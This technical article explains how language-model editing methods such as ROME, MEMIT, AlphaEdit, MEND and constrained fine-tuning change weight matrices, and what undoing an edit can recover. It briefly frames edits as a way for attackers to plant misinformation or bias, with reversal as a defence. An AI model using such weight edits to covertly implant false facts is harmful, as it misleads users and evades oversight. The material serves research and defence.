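# Undoing targeted edits to a neural network's weights, and what recovery assumes

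## What it means to edit a network and to undo the edit

A model edit is a small, deliberate change to the weights of a trained neural network, usually made to replace one fact with another. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a language model, and they determine what the network outputs for any input. Retraining a large model to correct one outdated fact is rarely practical, so researchers have developed ways to change a few of the weights directly. Sometimes an edit later has to be undone because the new fact was wrong or because somebody planted it. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat reversal as a defence against attackers who use edits to spread misinformation or bias.

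Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, gave an early formal definition of editing. An editor takes a network's weights and a constraint, such as "this input must get this label", and returns new weights that satisfy the constraint. It should do this reliably and efficiently, and change the network's outputs on other inputs as little as possible. Their experiments were on image classification and machine translation, but most of the evidence on undoing edits comes from edits to facts in language models with about 1 to 8 billion weights.

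### Where a language model keeps a fact

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. From the last vector it computes a probability for every possible next token. In a transformer, the design behind these models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (or feed-forward) block processes each position separately. MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

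An MLP block is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it, leaving out constant terms, as

$$FF(x) = f(x K^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key. Its product with the input x measures how well x matches some pattern. Each row $v_i$ of the second matrix is a value, and the block's output is the sum of all the values, weighted by how well their keys match x.

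Geva and colleagues tested whether keys respond to recognisable patterns by sampling 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer and collecting the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Annotators found at least one pattern for every key. One key in layer 13 fires on text that ends in a time range, and one in layer 16 on text about television shows. The evidence on values is thinner. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next word of its key's best example up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activates hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of the examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. So no row holds one fact that a repairer could simply delete.

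Editing work mostly uses a second version of the idea, from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They treat the block's second matrix W as one linear memory, in which $Wk \approx v$ for many pairs of vectors at once. The key vector k is now the whole pattern of activations that enters W at the last token of the subject's name, and the value vector v is W's output. On this view, editing a fact means changing W so that one k produces a different v. Their editing method, ROME, does this with a single closed-form update.

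### One fact and its edit

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, and an edit replaces the object o with a new object o'. Their dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 such edits, all of which change the object to a false one. *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) prints one record in full. Its subject is the French actress Danielle Darrieux, its relation is "mother tongue", and the edit changes the object from French to English.

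After a good edit, the model should complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". It should do the same for paraphrases, some of which CounterFact deliberately makes awkward by putting an unrelated sentence in front. The edit should not change the model's answers about other people's mother tongues. The record tests this with ten neighbourhood prompts about Léon Blum, Montesquieu, François Bayrou and other French speakers. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects, and a test on randomly chosen facts barely detects the damage.

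Editing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. If an edit changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English, for example, the model's answers should no longer give her and Blum the same mother tongue. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these consequences ripple effects, and its tests showed that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them. Undoing an edit also requires reversing any ripple effects it did cause.

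### Three goals

Whether anyone can undo an edit depends a good deal on what "undo" means. Call the original weights θ₀, the edited weights θ₁ and the repaired weights θ₂. There are three things a repairer might want:

1. Weight recovery: θ₂ equals θ₀, number for number.
2. Behavioural recovery on the edited fact: the repaired model gives the original output again when the prompt is about Darrieux's mother tongue.
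3. Behavioural recovery on all inputs: the repaired model gives the original output on every prompt.

Recovering the original weights also achieves the other two kinds of recovery. Neither of those guarantees recovering the weights, even if the network's original behavior is restored on all inputs. The order of the terms in Geva's formula doesn't affect their sum, so swapping two keys along with their values changes the weights but not what the network computes.

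An example shows how the edited fact can be restored while other facts stay wrong. Take a memory with two weights and one output, where a positive output means French and a negative one means English. The original weights are (1, 1). The key for Darrieux is (1, 0) and the key for Blum is (0.6, 0.8), so the outputs are 1 and 1.4, both French. An imprecise edit subtracts 2 from each weight. This changes Darrieux's output to −1, as intended, but also changes Blum's to −1.4.

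Someone then repairs the Darrieux fact by adding (2, 0), the smallest change that returns her output to its original value of 1. The weights are now (1, −1), so the second weight is still off by 2. Blum's output is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the model still treats him as a native speaker of English. The repair would look perfect in a test of Darrieux alone. In general, if E is the error left in the matrix after a repair, no test at the key k can detect it when $Ek = 0$.

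*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) makes the same point about deliberately damaged models. A repair can remove the part of the damage that affects the outputs and leave a weight error at right angles to it. The experimenters therefore score closeness to the original weights separately from success on the task. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a learned prefix in front of the prompt turns an edited answer ("midfielder") back into the original one ("quarterback") without changing the edited weights.

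A repaired model can score nearly the same as the original on a test set yet solve different problems. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights repaired a damaged copy of itself. With the repair applied only to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 110 of 200 held-out problems, all of which it had failed before the repair. The undamaged model solved 117, but the repaired copy failed 22 of those and solved 15 that the undamaged model failed. This was general damage to a larger model, not a factual edit, and with one sampled answer per problem, some of the 37 disagreements may be noise.

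The original model may itself be wrong about a fact. In 22.2% of the CounterFact tests that Meng and colleagues ran, the unedited GPT-2 XL (a model with 1.5 billion weights) already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one. In those cases, making the model output the true fact is a new edit rather than a recovery.

### What the repairer still has

The difficulty of undoing an edit depends mostly on what the person doing it has kept.

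Anyone with a copy of the original checkpoint (the saved file of weights) can achieve all three goals simply by loading it.

Anyone who has the edited model and the stored update matrix (the edited matrix minus the original) can undo the edit with one subtraction, taking the update away from the edited matrix. This recovers the original weights up to rounding error, provided that the stored update is complete and nobody has changed the weights since the edit.

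Someone else may have neither but know the edit request, such as changing Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They know which answer to restore, but not how the weights changed. Rerunning the editing method on the original model would reproduce the update, but they don't have that model. They can instead run the editor on the edited model with French as the target. This is called an inverse edit, and it is how Caddeo and colleagues revert edits.

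This cannot be expected to restore the weights, because there are far more unknowns than equations. GPT-2 XL has vectors of length 1,600, and its MLP blocks are four times as wide inside, the ratio that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives as typical. The second matrix of one block therefore has 6,400 × 1,600 entries, about 10 million. Even if the repairer knew the exact original value vector for Darrieux, the condition $Wk = v$ would supply only 1,600 equations. Caddeo and colleagues accordingly define reversibility as recovery of behaviour, explicitly not of parameters.

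Youssef and colleagues study the last case, in which the defender has the edited matrix and the untouched rest of the network but does not know the subject, the relation or either object. The edited matrix is the sum of the original and the update, $W' = W + N$, and both terms are unknown. Any matrix could be N, with W as the remainder, so the defender has to assume something about what edits look like. Youssef and colleagues assume that an edit makes the new object unusually prominent in the matrix, so that its traces are in the largest singular components (the largest of the simple pieces that add up to the matrix). If an edit does not look like that, the defender has no other way to separate N from W using the weights alone.

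### Two meanings of "local"

People call an edit local in two senses. In the first, the update is small enough, compared with the matrix it changes, that the network responds almost in proportion to it: $f(\theta + \delta) \approx f(\theta) + J\delta$, where δ is the update and J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. According to *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026), much of the work on changing models after training assumes this, and also assumes that a learned behaviour lies along a single direction. In the second sense, which is what editing papers usually mean by "locality", the edit changes one fact and leaves the others alone.

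An edit can be local in one way and not in the other. In the toy memory, adding (−80, 60) to the original weights of (1, 1) is a very large change. It takes Darrieux from 1 to −79 but leaves Blum at exactly 1.4, because −80 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.8 = 0. Limiting an edit to fewer weights also doesn't guarantee that it will disturb other outputs less. Sinitsin and colleagues forced an image classifier to give single test images random labels, and measured how far its error rate on the whole test set moved. The average shift was 3.8 percentage points when plain gradient descent could change all the weights, and 18.3 when it could change only the first group of blocks.

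"Local recoverability" seems to have no standard definition, and "recoverability" alone has several. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for the share of a layer's input that a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output, which has nothing to do with edits. *Model Repair* (2020) is closer to the subject because it treats the recovery of corrupted weights as a problem in robust statistics. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) uses a "recoverability factor", which is 1 when a reset restores the original behaviour and 0 when it restores none of it. Direct changes to the weights score 0 there, on models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights. However, the protocol doesn't include saving the old weights, so the reset has nothing to restore, and the score doesn't show that weight edits can't be undone.

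### Measuring a repair

Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful on a prompt if the new object now has a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies this comparison to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score applies it to prompts about neighbouring subjects, where the old object should still have the higher probability. Caddeo and colleagues use the same tests for an undone edit, with the original object as the target.

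Because these tests compare only two candidate answers, a model that gives French a probability of 2%, English 1% and some nonsense word 60% still passes. A repair should return the neighbourhood score to its value before the edit, which was 78.1% for GPT-2 XL and 83.0% for GPT-J (6 billion weights). A repaired model that scores close to 100% has therefore moved away from the original.

Youssef and colleagues compare the repaired model directly with the original. Reversal accuracy is the share of edited prompts on which the repaired model's next token matches the original model's. Editing accuracy is the share on which the repaired model still outputs the edited object, so lower is better. The two need not add up to 100%, because the repaired model may give neither the edited answer nor the original one. In one of their examples, the edit placed National Highway 45 in Venezuela, the original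 model answered Georgia, and the repaired model answered Mexico.

Comparing only the next token is also a crude test. In their sample outputs, David Beckham is a "soccer player" before the edit and a "footballer" after the repair, which counts as a miss although the meaning is the same. The prompt "Tim Tebow plays" originally continued with "for the New York Mets" and, after the repair, with "for the New York Jets", which counts as a match because both start with "for", although the team is different.

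KL divergence compares whole distributions. If P is the original model's distribution over next tokens and Q the repaired model's, it is

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

and it is zero only when the two are identical. It picks up changes that leave the top answer alone. But it covers only the prompts that somebody feeds in, and Youssef and colleagues computed it on the same facts they had used to test reversal. A low value there gives no information about Léon Blum.

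Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so it serves as a check for general damage. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each token. Caddeo and colleagues compute it on 1,000 sentences and treat values above 1,000 as a sign of collapse. Editing a single fact hardly changes it. After their ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the median perplexity was 1.00008 times the original, although every edit had made the new object more probable than the old one. Perplexity can therefore be back to normal while an edit is still fully in place.

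Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the model. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) reports scores in two modes, AG and TF, which usually stand for autoregressive generation, where the model writes freely, and teacher forcing, where the evaluator feeds it the correct answer token by token. For 1,024 edits to the model Phi-2 with MEMIT, a method that writes many facts at once, locality was 23.63 under AG and 69.38 under TF.

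Reversal accuracy and KL divergence also require the original model. Researchers have it because they made the edit themselves. A defender who has only the edited weights can apply a repair but cannot compute either score to check whether it worked.

### The reversal curse is a different problem

Papers on "reversing" edits, which means undoing changes to the weights, are easy to confuse with papers on the "reversal curse", which is the failure of language models trained on "A is B" to infer "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model answered correctly 96.7% of the time when the question followed the order of the training sentence, and 0.1% of the time when it went the other way. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse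 Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, later reduced the problem by also training on reversed text.

The reversal curse also affects edits. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues edited a Llama 3 model of 8 billion weights with AlphaEdit, a newer method in the same family as ROME. The edited model recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the direction of the edit and 0.88% in the other. So if an edit makes the model answer "England" when asked which country Paris is the capital of, the model will still hardly ever answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. If it answers "London" after someone undoes the edit, that is very weak evidence that the undoing worked, since the edit probably never changed that answer.

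## How editing methods change the weights

Removing an edit from a weight matrix requires knowing what the edit looks like, which depends on the editing method. ROME and its descendants calculate the update N in W' = W + N with a formula. Other methods get N from gradients, either through a trained helper network or through ordinary fine-tuning.

### ROME, step by step

ROME changes one matrix in one layer. Meng and colleagues chose the layer using causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model's answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the clean run (the vector a layer outputs at one token), and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

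Over 1,000 prompts, the noise cut that probability from 27.0% to 8.5% on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs over ten neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The experimenters then tried ROME at different layers and tokens, found that edits carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18 of 48, and used that layer for every fact. Whether a successful edit shows that the fact was stored at that layer is a separate question. Using a fixed layer is still convenient for anyone undoing an edit, because a default ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changes one known matrix out of the 96 in its MLP blocks.

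Next comes the key vector k, which ROME reads off at the last token of the subject's name. It varies with the words in front of the name, so ROME averages it over random snippets of text $x_j$ followed by the subject s:

$$k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} k(x_j + s)$$

The paper's appendix gives n = 20 snippets, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without snippets, the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The formula contains the subject but not the relation, so an edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue and an edit to her birthplace have almost the same key. Because the snippets are random, running ROME twice on the same original model gives two slightly different updates unless the second run reuses the first run's snippets.

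The new value v* has to make the rest of the network output the new object o'. ROME finds it by gradient descent on a vector z that replaces the MLP block's output at the subject's last token. All the weights stay fixed during this search, which minimises

$$L(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log P_z(o' \mid x_j + p) \;+\; KL\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here p is the edit prompt ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is"), p' is a prompt of the form "Danielle Darrieux is a", and $P_z$ is the model's output distribution with z in place. The first term makes the new object likely. The KL term is meant to keep the model's general description of the subject close to the original, but it doesn't always succeed. For example, after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text describing the game as a standard for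 Microsoft Office.

The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss is low enough. So v* is only one of many vectors that would work, and knowing the edit request isn't enough to deduce it.

The last step writes the pair (k, v*) into the matrix. Let the columns of K be keys that W already handles, and the columns of V their values. ROME minimises $\|W'K - V\|^2$ subject to $W'k = v^*$, so it gets the new fact exactly right and disturbs the old ones as little as it can. Meng and colleagues assume that W was already the best fit to the old pairs, which means $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ (a column vector) gives $W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

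$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

Multiplying by the inverse of C and choosing Λ so that $W'k = v^*$ holds gives the update:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}, \qquad u = C^{-1}k$$

In GPT-2 XL, v* − Wk is a column of 1,600 numbers, the difference between the target value and W's current output for the key k. The row $u^\top$ has 6,400 numbers and determines which inputs the change affects. The number $u^\top k$ scales the change so that the edited matrix maps k to exactly v*.

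C is the second-moment matrix of the keys, a 6,400 × 6,400 table that records how large the entries of typical keys are and how they vary together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 key vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia. C can be either an average or a sum over these vectors, because a constant factor in C cancels between the fraction's numerator and denominator.

The update has rank one because it is a column times a row. Every row of N is a multiple of $u^\top$ and every column a multiple of v* − Wk, so 8,000 numbers determine all 10.24 million entries. For any other input q, the output changes by

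$$(v^* - Wk)\,\frac{u^\top q}{u^\top k}$$

The edit therefore shifts every output along the same direction, by an amount that depends on q. The factor $C^{-1}$ makes u small in directions where ordinary keys are large, so the shift is small for most text. The output is unchanged only when $u^\top q = 0$.

### A two-by-two example

Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 2). Before the edit, Wk = (1, 0), so the gap v* − Wk is (−1, 2). Since C is the identity, u = k = (1, 0) and $u^\top k = 1$. The update and the edited matrix are

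$$N = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix maps k to (0, 2), as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1) because it is at right angles to u. A key between the two, (0.6, 0.8), used to give (0.6, 0.8) and now gives (0, 2), the same output as the edited fact, which illustrates how an edit can spill over to a neighbour.

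The example also shows what an exact constraint does to the old value. Suppose the original matrix had been

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

instead, with the same C, k and v*. Then the gap would be (−5, −5), and the edited matrix would come out exactly the same, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). In general, adding any column t times the row $u^\top$ to W leaves W' unchanged for a given v*. So even a repairer who knew k and C perfectly would still be missing t, which is 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. Those are the numbers that held the old value. It's a much smaller gap than the 10 million entries of the whole matrix, but the edited matrix by itself has nothing to fill it with.

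Any update that turns Wk into v* has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at least ‖v* − Wk‖ / ‖k‖. ROME reaches this minimum only when u points along k, as it does here. The update N has norm √5 ≈ 2.24 and the original matrix W has norm √2 ≈ 1.41, so the update is about 1.6 times as large as W. The ratio should be far smaller for a matrix with millions of entries, but the formula sets no upper limit on it.

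### The formula in ROME's code

The published code did not implement the published formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it mixes two keys: the averaged key k and the key of the bare prompt without snippets, which we can write as $k_o$. The code computes

$$N_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v^* - Wk_o)\,u^\top}{u^\top k_o}, \qquad u = C^{-1}k$$

In the correct formula, the denominator $k^\top C^{-1}k$ is always positive. With two different keys, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the same example with k = (1, 0) but $k_o$ = (0.1, 1), the gap is (−0.1, 1), and dividing it by 0.1 gives (−1, 10). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (10, 1). It correctly maps the bare key to (0, 2), so the edit passes the basic test. But it maps the averaged key to (0, 10), and the update's norm grows from 2.2 to about 10.

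Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli made 5,000 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-J and saw the update norms split into two clusters, one of them far larger than the other. Edits in the larger cluster can wreck the model at a single stroke. Their corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere:

$$N_{\text{r-ROME}} = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,u^\top}{u^\top k}$$

This is the formula from the ROME paper. Its updates were orders of magnitude smaller where the old code had gone wrong. On single edits, the paraphrase score rose from 96.3% to 99.1% and the neighbourhood score from 75.8% to 80.6%, while success on the edit prompt fell from 99.9% to 99.7%. p-ROME, a variant that uses the bare key everywhere, also avoided the problem but generalized less well to paraphrases.

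Edits can still fail when the keys are consistent. In the toy case, r-ROME leaves the output for the bare key at (0, 1.2), well short of (0, 2), because the bare key barely overlaps with the averaged one. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports the same problem in real models with C-ROME, which also edits with averaged keys. On facts that had caused collapse with the original code, C-ROME's edits mostly failed. Putting one of the editing snippets in front of the test prompt made all the edits succeed on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but generalisation was still only 17% and 33%, respectively.

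"Edited with ROME" is therefore an incomplete description of an edit. Rebuilding the update from the paper's formula gives the wrong matrix if the editor ran the original code, but the formula and the code both produce a rank-one update with the same row direction $u^\top$.

A second ROME edit to the same model uses the current matrix in place of W and searches for its v* in the already edited network, so it depends on the first edit. Its key hardly depends on that edit, because the input to W at layer 18 comes from earlier layers, which ROME doesn't change. With the same snippets, the subject's key stays exactly the same.

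### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced its exact constraint with a compromise between old and new facts. Their method, MEMIT, minimises the total squared error over both. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts and the columns of $V_1$ their target values, the solution for one layer is

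$$N = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

R holds the gaps between target and current values, one column per fact. $C_0$ is a constant λ times the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary keys. λ is typically 15,000 and sets how much the old facts count. Unlike in ROME, this constant does not cancel. A larger λ makes the update smaller and stores the new facts less exactly.

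With a single new fact, the formula reduces to

$$N = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,u^\top}{1 + u^\top k}, \qquad u = C_0^{-1}k$$

This is ROME's update with an extra 1 in the denominator, so it has the same direction but is smaller. In the 2 × 2 example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, it is half of ROME's update, and the edited matrix maps k to (0.5, 1), halfway between the old value and the new one. Because this result still depends on the old value, someone who knew k, $C_0$ and v* exactly could solve for the old value, (1, 0), which they could not do after ROME's update. A defender who has only the edited weights does not know any of these three quantities for certain.

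Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, checked how much the difference matters in practice by restricting MEMIT to one layer and making 1,000 single edits with each method. On GPT-2 XL the scores were nearly identical, with paraphrase scores of 97.9% for ROME and 97.85% for MEMIT. On Llama 2 (7 billion weights) MEMIT reached 91.7% against ROME's 96.7%. They also derived a batch version of ROME called EMMET, which keeps the exact constraint for every fact:

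$$N = R\,(K_1^\top C^{-1} K_1)^{-1} K_1^\top C^{-1}$$

The matrix in the brackets tends to be numerically unstable, so in practice EMMET adds 0.1 to its diagonal, which makes the method slightly inexact too.

MEMIT's second change is to divide the work among layers. It first finds a hidden state z at the last of the chosen layers, L, that makes the model output the new object, by the same kind of gradient search that ROME uses for v*. Then it edits the layers in ascending order. At layer l, each fact's share of the change is

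$$\frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

where $h^L$ is the current hidden state at layer L. In GPT-J the layers are 3 to 8, so layer 3 takes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all of the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each layer, because a change in layer 3 alters the keys in layers 4 to 8. If an early layer falls short of its share, later ones make up part of the difference.

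In a sequence of edits, earlier MEMIT edits affect later ones through the keys as well as through the weights. The updates in different layers also depend on one another, so removing only the layer 3 update would leave the other five applied to keys they were not computed for.

Within each layer, the rank of N is at most the number of facts in the batch or the smaller dimension of the matrix, whichever is lower. That dimension is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, so a batch of a few thousand facts can produce an update with no low-rank structure. MEMIT also computes the edits jointly. The inverse matrix contains all the new keys, so leaving one fact out of the batch would generally change what MEMIT writes for the others.

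Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch. The edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of edit prompts, while the neighbourhood score fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. When ROME made 10,000 edits one at a time, both measures ended near 50%.

Some implementations also limit how far an edit may move the hidden state. The MEMIT settings in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) cap the change at 0.75 times the norm of the original hidden state for GPT-J and 0.9 times for LLaMA. The cap applies to the target hidden state rather than the weight update, whose size also depends on the keys.

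### AlphaEdit: staying out of the way of old facts

MEMIT balances preserving old facts against storing new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) tries to avoid this trade-off by allowing only updates that have no effect on a sample of old keys. The method collects 100,000 such keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and looks for their null space, the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. If the columns of $\hat U$ are unit vectors spanning that space, then $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ is a projection matrix, and any update multiplied by $P$ on the right gives zero on every column of $K_0$.

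AlphaEdit then minimises the error on the new facts over updates of this form, with a penalty on the update's size and another on changes at the keys of earlier edits, $K_p$. The result is

$$N = R\,K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

In the 2 × 2 example, suppose that the key (0.6, 0.8) belongs to a fact worth preserving. The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out the size penalty for simplicity, the projected edit that maps k to (0, 2) is

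$$N = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.75 \\ 2 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 2 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (0.6, 0.8) still gives (0.6, 0.8), whereas ROME's edit changed its output to (0, 2). This requires a larger update, with a norm of 2.8 instead of 2.2. The unprotected key (0, 1) now gives (0.75, −0.5). If the size penalty were restored, the edit would cover only 39% of the distance to its target.

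Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli note that ROME's matrix C is invertible once the sample contains 6,400 independent keys, which in practice it always does. An invertible matrix has no null space beyond the zero vector, so AlphaEdit has to treat small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01. The proof that preserved outputs stay the same assumes an exact null space. With a cut-off, the protection is approximate and covers only directions in which the sampled keys have small components.

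In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original experiments with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They confirmed the published editing scores, including 99% success on edit prompts for Llama 3 (8 billion weights). But the neighbourhood score on that model fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, close to the 67.9% that Fang and colleagues had reported. The projection therefore did not protect many of the facts most similar to the edited ones. AlphaEdit's advantage also carried over unevenly to newer model families such as Gemma 2 and Phi-3, whose MLP blocks differ from the design that the code assumes.

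An AlphaEdit update is similar to a MEMIT update in rank and in the layers it changes. Its rank is at most the number of facts in the batch, and it changes layers 13 to 17 of GPT-2 XL, 3 to 8 of GPT-J and 4 to 8 of Llama 3. It depends more on earlier edits than a MEMIT update does, because its formula includes their keys. If a later edit has exactly the same key as an earlier one, the penalty on $K_p$ keeps the value in that layer from moving more than halfway to its new target. Recomputing an AlphaEdit update therefore requires the keys of every earlier edit as well as the request.

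### MEND: a network that rewrites gradients

Gradients offer another route to an update, and they share some of the same structure. In the 2 × 2 example, the gradient of the error ½‖Wk − v*‖² with respect to W is $(Wk - v^*)k^\top$, a column times a row. Subtracting it once from W gives exactly the W' that ROME gave. In a language model, the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight matrix is a sum of such products, one for each token:

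$$\nabla_W L = \sum_i d_i\, a_i^\top$$

where $a_i$ is the input to the matrix at token i and $d_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there.

A raw gradient step on one example tends to overfit. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trained small editor networks to improve it. Their method, MEND, takes each pair $(a_i, d_i)$, turns it into a new pair $(\tilde a_i, \tilde d_i)$, and applies

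$$W' = W - \alpha \sum_i \tilde d_i\, \tilde a_i^\top$$

with a learned step size α for each layer. Working on the pairs keeps the editor small. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, even a linear map from the full gradient to a rank-one update would need about two trillion parameters, while a pair has only 20,000 numbers.

The editor networks begin as identity functions, so an untrained MEND takes an ordinary gradient step. Each round of training then goes as follows:

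1. Draw an edit request, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated input from a training set.
2. Compute the gradient for the request, pass its pairs through the editor networks and apply the update to the original model.
3. Compute the loss, which is a weighted sum of two terms: the negative log-probability of the right answer to the paraphrase, and the KL divergence between the original and edited models on the unrelated input.
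4. Adjust the editor networks to lower this loss, and start the next round from the original weights.

Once trained, MEND makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME on GPT-2 XL. Its edits were less precise in the tests that Meng and colleagues ran on CounterFact. On GPT-2 XL, MEND succeeded on 99.1% of edit prompts, but its paraphrase score was 65.4%, compared with 96.4% for ROME, and its neighbourhood score was 37.9%, compared with 75.4%. Meng and colleagues developed ROME, but they also trained a MEND editor on CounterFact itself, and its neighbourhood score was even lower, at 5.5%.

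The rank of a MEND update is at most the number of tokens in the edit example. The user picks the layers before training, usually the last few, so a search of the middle layers would miss the edit. MEND has no term for earlier edits, but it computes its gradient on the current weights, so the order of edits still matters. A trained network produces the update's directions, so a repairer without that network has no formula like $u = C^{-1}k$ to narrow them down.

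### Fine-tuning a single layer

The plainest method is to go on training the model on the new fact, with most of its weights frozen. Meng and colleagues' version minimises −log P(o' | p) over one MLP matrix with Adam, a standard optimiser, and stops when the loss reaches 0.03. At each step Adam changes the matrix by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s} + \epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, s is a running average of its squared entries, and ε is a tiny constant. The division takes place entry by entry.

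With plain gradient descent on one prompt, the inputs $a_i$ to the matrix would stay the same at every step because the layers below it are frozen, so the rank of the total update could never exceed the number of tokens, however many steps the training took. Adam rescales each entry separately, which generally breaks this structure, so the finished update can have full rank.

Unconstrained fine-tuning also spills over badly. On GPT-2 XL it succeeded on every edit prompt, but the neighbourhood score fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) had proposed a remedy for an older family of models, which is to bound the change to each weight. In Meng and colleagues' implementation, training clamps every weight to within a distance ε of its original value after each step:

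$$|W'_{ij} - W_{ij}| \le \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.0005, the neighbourhood score recovered to 70.3%, but the paraphrase score dropped from 87.9% to 48.7%. This is the only method here that strictly limits the size of the update. For a 1,600 × 6,400 matrix, the norm of N can't exceed 0.0005 × 3,200 = 1.6. The clamp works entry by entry, so it doesn't restore a low rank.

The editor tunes the choice of layer. Meng and colleagues searched over layers and chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J for plain fine-tuning, and layer 0 in both for the constrained version. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, the best block of BERT-Base for changing 32 facts was block 11 when training began from a fine-tuned model and block 0 when it began from a pretrained one.

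Researchers long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline, but *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes much of its poor record to flawed implementations. The paper presents LocFT-BF, which tunes only selected parts of the network, and reports that it outperforms other leading editors and scales to 100,000 edits and to models with 72 billion weights. If such methods become common, repair techniques that assume an edit is a rank-one update in a middle layer will often be wrong about what changed.

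### The traces side by side

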